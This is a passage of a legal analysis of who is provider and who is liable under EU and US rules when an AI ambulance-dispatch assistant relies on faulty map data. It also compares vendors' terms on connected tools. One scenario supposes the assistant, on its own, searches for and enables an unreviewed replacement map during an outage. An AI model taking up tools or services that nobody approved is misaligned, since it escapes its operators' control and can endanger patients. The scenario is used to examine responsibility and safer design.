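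A mapping tool made for drivers in general is not intended for emergency dispatch. The draft's bank example supports treating it separately from the dispatch assistant. If a credit-scoring system takes input from another AI system that calculates the bank's capital requirements, only the credit-scoring system is high-risk. However, the draft also treats some combinations of AI systems as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and travel times clearly influence which ambulance a patient gets.

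The European Commission leaves the boundary between such systems to be assessed case by case. Providers and authorities may have to describe each system's hardware and software components, its objectives, its inputs and outputs, and its interface with other systems. The vendor's technical description would therefore be important evidence of where the assistant ends. Even if an authority treated the assistant and the map as one high-risk system, that alone would not make the mapping company its provider.

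### The vendor shipped the mapping tool

If the mapping tool came with the assistant, the vendor is the provider under the AI Act, because it assessed and marketed the two together. The city is the deployer. The vendor must have expected the mapping company to update its road data, so the update is not a substantial modification. The vendor still had to show that the assistant was accurate and robust enough for its purpose. If it never tested what happens when a road on the map is closed, it may have breached that duty. The mapping company owes the vendor the help specified in their written agreement, which could have included advance notice of updates.

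The patient's heirs have a strong claim under the EU Product Liability Directive. The vendor connected the mapping service to its software, so it is liable for a defective component as well as for the software itself. The mapping company can hardly argue that it supplied only information, since the directive gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a related service. Each company is liable for the full amount.

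Several other provisions in the European Parliament and Council's text help the heirs:

- Article 7 lists, among the factors for judging a defect, whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. A dispatch assistant exists to prevent deaths and serious injuries, so its failure here would weigh heavily.
- Under Article 13, a careless dispatcher would not reduce what the companies owe the heirs.
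- Article 5 allows claims by anyone who succeeds to the injured person's right. It also covers those who take over the right by law or contract, such as an insurer that has paid for treatment.
- Article 16 gives claimants three years, starting when they know or should know of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If the heirs learn of the faulty map only from an inquiry in 2029, the period will probably not start before then.

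In the American version, the agency's call data includes the patient's location, which becomes Government Data under GSA's clause once the agency enters it. The mapping company is probably a subcontractor, because it receives the location while serving the contractor. The contractor must use best efforts to check the company but probably doesn't have to pass the clause down to it, because the company does no work on the language model. For the security approval, the contractor documents the mapping tool as a third-party resource, and an agency official accepts the risk of using it.

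A contractor could do all this and the assistant could still send the ambulance to a closed bridge. The security approval protects federal data, but the road error was in the mapping company's data. The procurement clause may require notice of a change that makes the assistant's answers worse, but the contractor has seven days to give it, and the patient died on the day of the update.

Under American law, the vendor is liable if the court treats the assistant as a product and finds it defective. The mapping company may also be liable for its own component, since courts have treated aeronautical charts as products and road data for dispatch software is similar. The family can sue either company for negligence even if the court finds that neither sold a product.

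The family can also sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims for negligence by federal employees but not strict liability claims. A dispatcher who ignored a radio report that the bridge was closed would probably be negligent. But the government can't be sued over policy choices, and it might argue that choosing a dispatch product was one.

The vendor may have a defence only because its customer is the federal government. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a military helicopter, a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. Courts disagree on how far the defence extends beyond military equipment. It probably would not help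 a vendor that sold the agency a standard product with a standard map.

### The buyer chose the tool from the vendor's catalogue

Now suppose the assistant came without a mapping tool and the city chose one from the vendor's catalogue. Whether the city becomes the provider depends mainly on what the vendor did before listing the tool. If the vendor named the tool in its conformity assessment and tested it with the assistant, the connection was a planned change and the vendor remains the provider. If the vendor only ran an automatic scan for malicious code, the city has probably made an unplanned change that affects accuracy, and may have become the provider.

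The city's administrator may see the same button in both cases. The catalogue for a high-risk system should therefore show which entries the conformity assessment covers and under what limits. Otherwise, a city could take on a provider's duties by choosing one of two maps that look equally official.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the vendor is liable for the map if listing it in the vendor's catalogue counts as consent. The vendor can't rely much on having offered a choice of five maps, because it knew that the assistant couldn't work without one.

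Under GSA's clause, the mapping company is probably a subcontractor if the contractor pays for the map service, and the agency's own supplier if the agency pays. In either case, the agency's official has to accept the risk of the connection. The contractor must also document the tool if it is part of the certified service.

An American court might consider whether the vendor should have warned the agency. The assistant requires a map to propose an ambulance. Requiring the part is the first condition for a duty to warn under the Supreme Court's maritime rule, and New York's test is similar. The vendor could answer that every dispatcher knows maps contain mistakes. But a dispatcher may not know that the assistant accepts new road data without checking it, or that it displays a 6-minute estimate the same way whether the data is an hour or a year old. California's rule is narrower, though the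 family could argue there that the assistant contributed substantially to the harm by turning the map's error into an instruction.

### The buyer connected an unapproved tool

In this version the vendor shipped a tested map, but a manager connected a cheaper one by entering its address. The city probably becomes the provider. The map's travel times determine which ambulance goes, so the vendor's evidence of accuracy no longer covers the system in use. The city should have carried out a new conformity assessment before using the cheaper map. It also breached its duties as a deployer if the vendor's instructions allowed only approved tools.

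The vendor stops being the provider of the city's modified assistant but must still help the city comply.

The vendor did not consent to the cheaper map, so the Product Liability Directive does not make it liable for the map's defects. It can still be liable for a defect in its own assistant. The vendor can expect customers to attach imperfect maps to an assistant with an open connection, and it might have compared each proposed route with the ambulances' recent journeys. The assistant could then have displayed a warning if no ambulance had crossed the bridge for three weeks.

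The heirs can also claim against the mapping company if its tool counts as a product. The company would reply that it supplied information, which is not a product. But the company built the routing software and fed its own road data into it, so the heirs could argue that the complete mapping tool was defective. That argument seems stronger than the same argument against a company that only publishes a database.

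If the federal agency makes the connection, the mapping company supplies the agency and so is not the contractor's subcontractor. The contractor keeps its duties for the data it holds and for helping the agency configure the assistant. The agency has to authorise the connection, so if a manager made it without asking, no official accepted the risk.

This failure could also weaken the government's defence in court. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the protection for policy choices does not apply when a federal employee violates a specific mandatory rule. If the agency's rules required approval for every new connection, the manager had no discretion to skip it. The family would still have to prove negligence under state law and show that an approval process concerned with security would have prevented the accident.

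The vendor could argue that the agency altered the product, but this defence is weak if the manager used the vendor's own connection menu.

### The assistant found the tool while running

Finally, suppose the vendor's tested map goes offline for ten minutes. The assistant searches for a replacement, enables one that nobody has reviewed, and receives the wrong road data from it.

CERRE leaves open who is responsible when an agent built for general use enters a high-risk area by itself. The dispatch case is easier in one respect, because the assistant was high-risk from the start and can be compared with its conformity assessment. But neither the city nor the mapping company decided to make this change, so the vendor seems to remain the provider by default.

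The switch was a planned change only if the vendor had assessed a closed catalogue of replacement maps and restricted the assistant to it. If the vendor had delivered the search feature disabled, with a clear warning, and the city had enabled it, the city's decision would look like the modification instead.

The Product Liability Directive also supports holding the vendor liable. A court judging the assistant must consider the effect of any ability to acquire new features after sale, and an assistant that can replace its own map has that ability. If the court also found that the connection was within the vendor's control, the mapping company would be liable for the full amount too, even if it had never heard of the assistant. That seems harsh for a small company that made its map for hikers, though it might be able to show that the assistant's design caused the defect.

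Under the federal rules, the connection should not have happened. The contractor could hardly show best efforts in choosing a company it had never checked, and the patient's location has gone to that company without any agreed protection. The contractor can comply with FedRAMP's advance notice period only by limiting the assistant to services it has already documented. If the agency enabled open searching, it takes on part of the contractor's responsibility.

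No American appeals court appears to have decided a case like this. The vendor would lose the argument that its customer altered the product, because the customer did nothing. The family would probably argue that the vendor was careless to let a life-critical system pick an unknown source when the system could have alerted the dispatcher that the map was unavailable.

### The results

In the table, "settled" means the text of the rules is clear, even if no court has applied it. "Arguable" means the rules support more than one answer. "Open" means the rules contain no test that fits the situation. The columns on the AI Act and EU liability concern the city, and the other three concern the federal agency.

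| How the map was attached | Provider under the EU AI Act | GSA's procurement clause | US security approval | EU product liability | US liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor shipped it | Settled: the vendor | Arguable: contractor must check the mapping company but probably need not pass the clause down | Settled: contractor documents the map and the agency accepts the risk | Settled: vendor and mapping company, each for the full amount | Arguable: vendor, mapping company, and the government if its staff were careless |
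| Buyer chose it from the catalogue | Arguable: the vendor if it assessed this map, otherwise the city | Arguable: depends on who buys the map service | Arguable: agency accepts the risk; contractor may also have to document the map | Arguable: vendor and mapping company if the listing amounts to consent | Arguable: as above, with more weight on missing warnings |
| Buyer connected an unapproved one | Arguable: probably the city | Settled: mapping company is not a subcontractor | Settled: agency must authorise the connection | Open for the city; arguable for the mapping company and for defects in the assistant itself | Arguable: government and mapping company; vendor if it should have warned |
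| Assistant found it | Open: the vendor by default | Arguable: contractor can hardly show best efforts | Arguable: contractor breaches the notice rule unless it had documented the map or the agency enabled open searching | Arguable: probably the vendor, and then the mapping company too | Open: probably the vendor, for careless design |

### Where the rules disagree

EU laws differ most sharply over the city that connected an unapproved map. The city probably becomes the provider under the AI Act, though it may not count as the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The directive borrows the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, but it also requires the modifier to make the product available or put it into service. Both terms refer to a commercial activity, and sending ambulances to residents may not be one. The AI Act's rule on substantial modification has no such condition.

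An older case suggests that the city should not rely on this. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital flushed a donated kidney with a defective fluid it had prepared, which made the kidney unusable. The hospital argued that it had no economic purpose, because taxpayers funded the treatment and the patient paid nothing. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that defence under the 1985 product liability rules. The new directive uses different wording, so a court could decide differently. If the city is not a manufacturer, the heirs would have to use national law on the liability of public bodies, which often requires proof of fault.

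For the catalogue tool, each set of rules depends on a different fact. Under the AI Act, it is what the vendor assessed; under GSA's clause, which company buys from which; and under the Product Liability Directive, whether the vendor authorised the connection. If a vendor listed a map that it had never assessed, itself paid for the map service and advertised the combination, the city could be the provider under the AI Act while the vendor was liable to the heirs for the map. Both parts of this odd result are defensible, because the city should not have used an unassessed combination to send ambulances and the vendor should not have promoted one.

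The rules also differ on the map the assistant found. The federal rules mainly require names and documents in advance, so they leave almost no room for a supplier nobody has chosen. Product liability law applies after harm occurs and can make the vendor pay even though nobody chose the supplier. An American contractor therefore has two reasons to disable open searching in a dispatch system, while a vendor in Europe could in theory leave it on and insure the risk, if it met the AI Act's accuracy requirements.

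The mapping company has the largest gap between its duties before the accident and its liability afterwards. When the vendor ships the map, the AI Act requires little more of the company than the help specified in their written agreement, and GSA's clause probably doesn't apply to it. Yet in Europe the company may have to compensate the heirs in full. Its contract with the vendor therefore determines most of what it must do to prevent such an accident.

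### Vendors' terms on connected tools

The published terms of the large general assistants show how vendors usually write these contracts. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover what it calls apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services. The customer uses apps at its own risk and is "solely responsible" for the actions it takes with them. OpenAI may review or remove connected services but is not obliged to, and it says it neither develops nor verifies third-party apps. It also accepts no responsibility for data once a third party's service has received it.

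The terms treat agents similarly. The customer is responsible for what an agent does on its behalf, including any purchases, and must supervise the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. A city whose agent found a faulty map would therefore have little basis for complaining to OpenAI, even though the city never chose the map.

A customer that adds a custom app must also ensure that the app and the outside service comply with OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*, which extend to connections through the Model Context Protocol. A city that connected a map this way would therefore be answerable to OpenAI for the compliance of a service it doesn't control.

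Business customers get no broader promise about outside tools. OpenAI's *Business terms* exclude third-party offerings from the services OpenAI sells. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement adds that customers choose third-party services in their "sole discretion" and accept the outside company's terms. OpenAI does offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses if someone claims that ChatGPT's output infringes intellectual property, but it excludes output whose infringing part came from a third-party offering. The indemnity would not help with a claim over a death in any case.

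Anthropic's consumer terms are similar. They make the use of third-party services and integrations "at your own risk", as quoted in *Provision record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. In its guidance on connectors, Anthropic tells users to review each connector's data practices before connecting it.

Both companies also set conditions for tool developers. Anthropic's directory terms make developers promise that their software and its ordinary use comply with all applicable laws. The 2025 version went further and made developers indemnify Anthropic against any claims arising from their server or from users' interaction with it. An indemnity is worth only what the developer can pay, and a lone programmer who published a free map connector could not cover a claim for a death.

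Anthropic's directory rules also bar connectors in medical and other high-risk fields from enabling irreversible or high-consequence actions unless the user explicitly confirms them. Sending an ambulance is such an action, but the rule would not have stopped the error. The mapping tool only returned data, and the dispatcher did confirm the action, based on a wrong estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly in how they describe outside tools. OpenAI states in its terms that it does not verify third-party apps, while Anthropic marks some connectors as Verified. Both leave the customer with the risk, but in a European court the Verified mark would give an injured person a better argument that the vendor had authorised the connection.

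### How contracts move costs between businesses

Suppose the vendor shipped the map and a European court awards the heirs €600,000. They may collect the whole sum from the vendor. The vendor can seek a share from the mapping company under national law, but their contract limits the mapping company's liability to €50,000, so the vendor bears the other €550,000. If the mapping company had instead agreed to indemnify the vendor in full, the vendor could have recovered the whole sum, provided the mapping company was solvent.

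If the heirs sue the mapping company first, it has to pay them €600,000 despite the limit. It can then seek a share from the vendor. The wording of the contract and national law determine whether the limit also entitles the mapping company to recover the remaining €550,000. In each version the heirs receive the same amount, and the contract affects only which company loses money in the end.

Terms of this kind also affect the city's own losses, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. To recover the cost of an inquiry and a replacement system, the city has to rely mainly on its contract with the vendor, and a clause saying that the city uses outside tools at its own risk could defeat the claim.

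The federal agency is better protected because GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, so an agency generally can't give a vendor an unlimited indemnity. A vendor that relies on its customers to cover claims over connected tools therefore can't expect the US government to do so.

Contracts can help prevent errors as well as divide their cost. The vendor could require the mapping company to announce each update a day ahead, keep the previous version available and report known errors within an hour. The vendor could then compare the two versions before dispatchers used the new one. Listing every road that had changed from closed to open might have exposed the error about the bridge.

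### What contracts cannot remove

Under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. The patient never accepted the vendor's terms, but the result would be the same if she had.

The terms can still help to show that the vendor did not authorise a connection, but only if they match its conduct. If the vendor's brochure shows the assistant and the map working together, a sentence in the terms will not be enough to show that the map is an unrelated company's product.

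The European Commission takes a similar approach to high-risk classification in its draft guidelines. A vendor that prohibited emergency use in its terms but demonstrated the product in an ambulance control room could not rely on the prohibition to avoid that classification.

Article 15 protects only claims under the directive. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union leave open claims under national law, which vendors can sometimes limit, within national rules on unfair terms. These limits matter more for losses the directive doesn't cover, such as a payment to the wrong account.

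A private agreement can't waive the AI Act's duties, because they are owed to the public and an authority enforces them. Companies can divide the duties differently by contract after one of them rebrands a system, but the European Commission's draft mentions no such agreements for a substantial modification or a change of purpose.

The city that connected an unapproved map could therefore pay the vendor to run the tests and write the documents. The two could also agree that the vendor would reimburse any losses caused by bad advice. But if nobody did the assessment, the authority would take action against the city, whatever the contract said. The vendor also could not use its terms to refuse all help, because Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate and an authority can fine it if it doesn't.

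### How far American terms bind the injured person

American law reaches much the same result for this patient, because a contract normally binds only those who agree to it. She had no agreement with the vendor or the mapping company, so their limits on liability do not apply to her family's claims. Section 18 of the Third Restatement goes further for new products, providing that a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers do not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury.

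Terms have more effect when the injured person accepted them, as the user of a medication assistant would have done. American courts often enforce clauses that send disputes to private arbitration and prohibit group claims. These clauses leave the claim intact but can make a small one too expensive to pursue. In some states they can also bind the family after the user's death, because the family's claim derives from the user's.

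A court would probably give the vendor's terms little weight as a warning, because their sentence about outside tools was general and the agency's purchasing office had accepted them two months before the accident. The dispatcher choosing between the two ambulances needed to see, next to the 6-minute estimate, that the road data had changed that morning.
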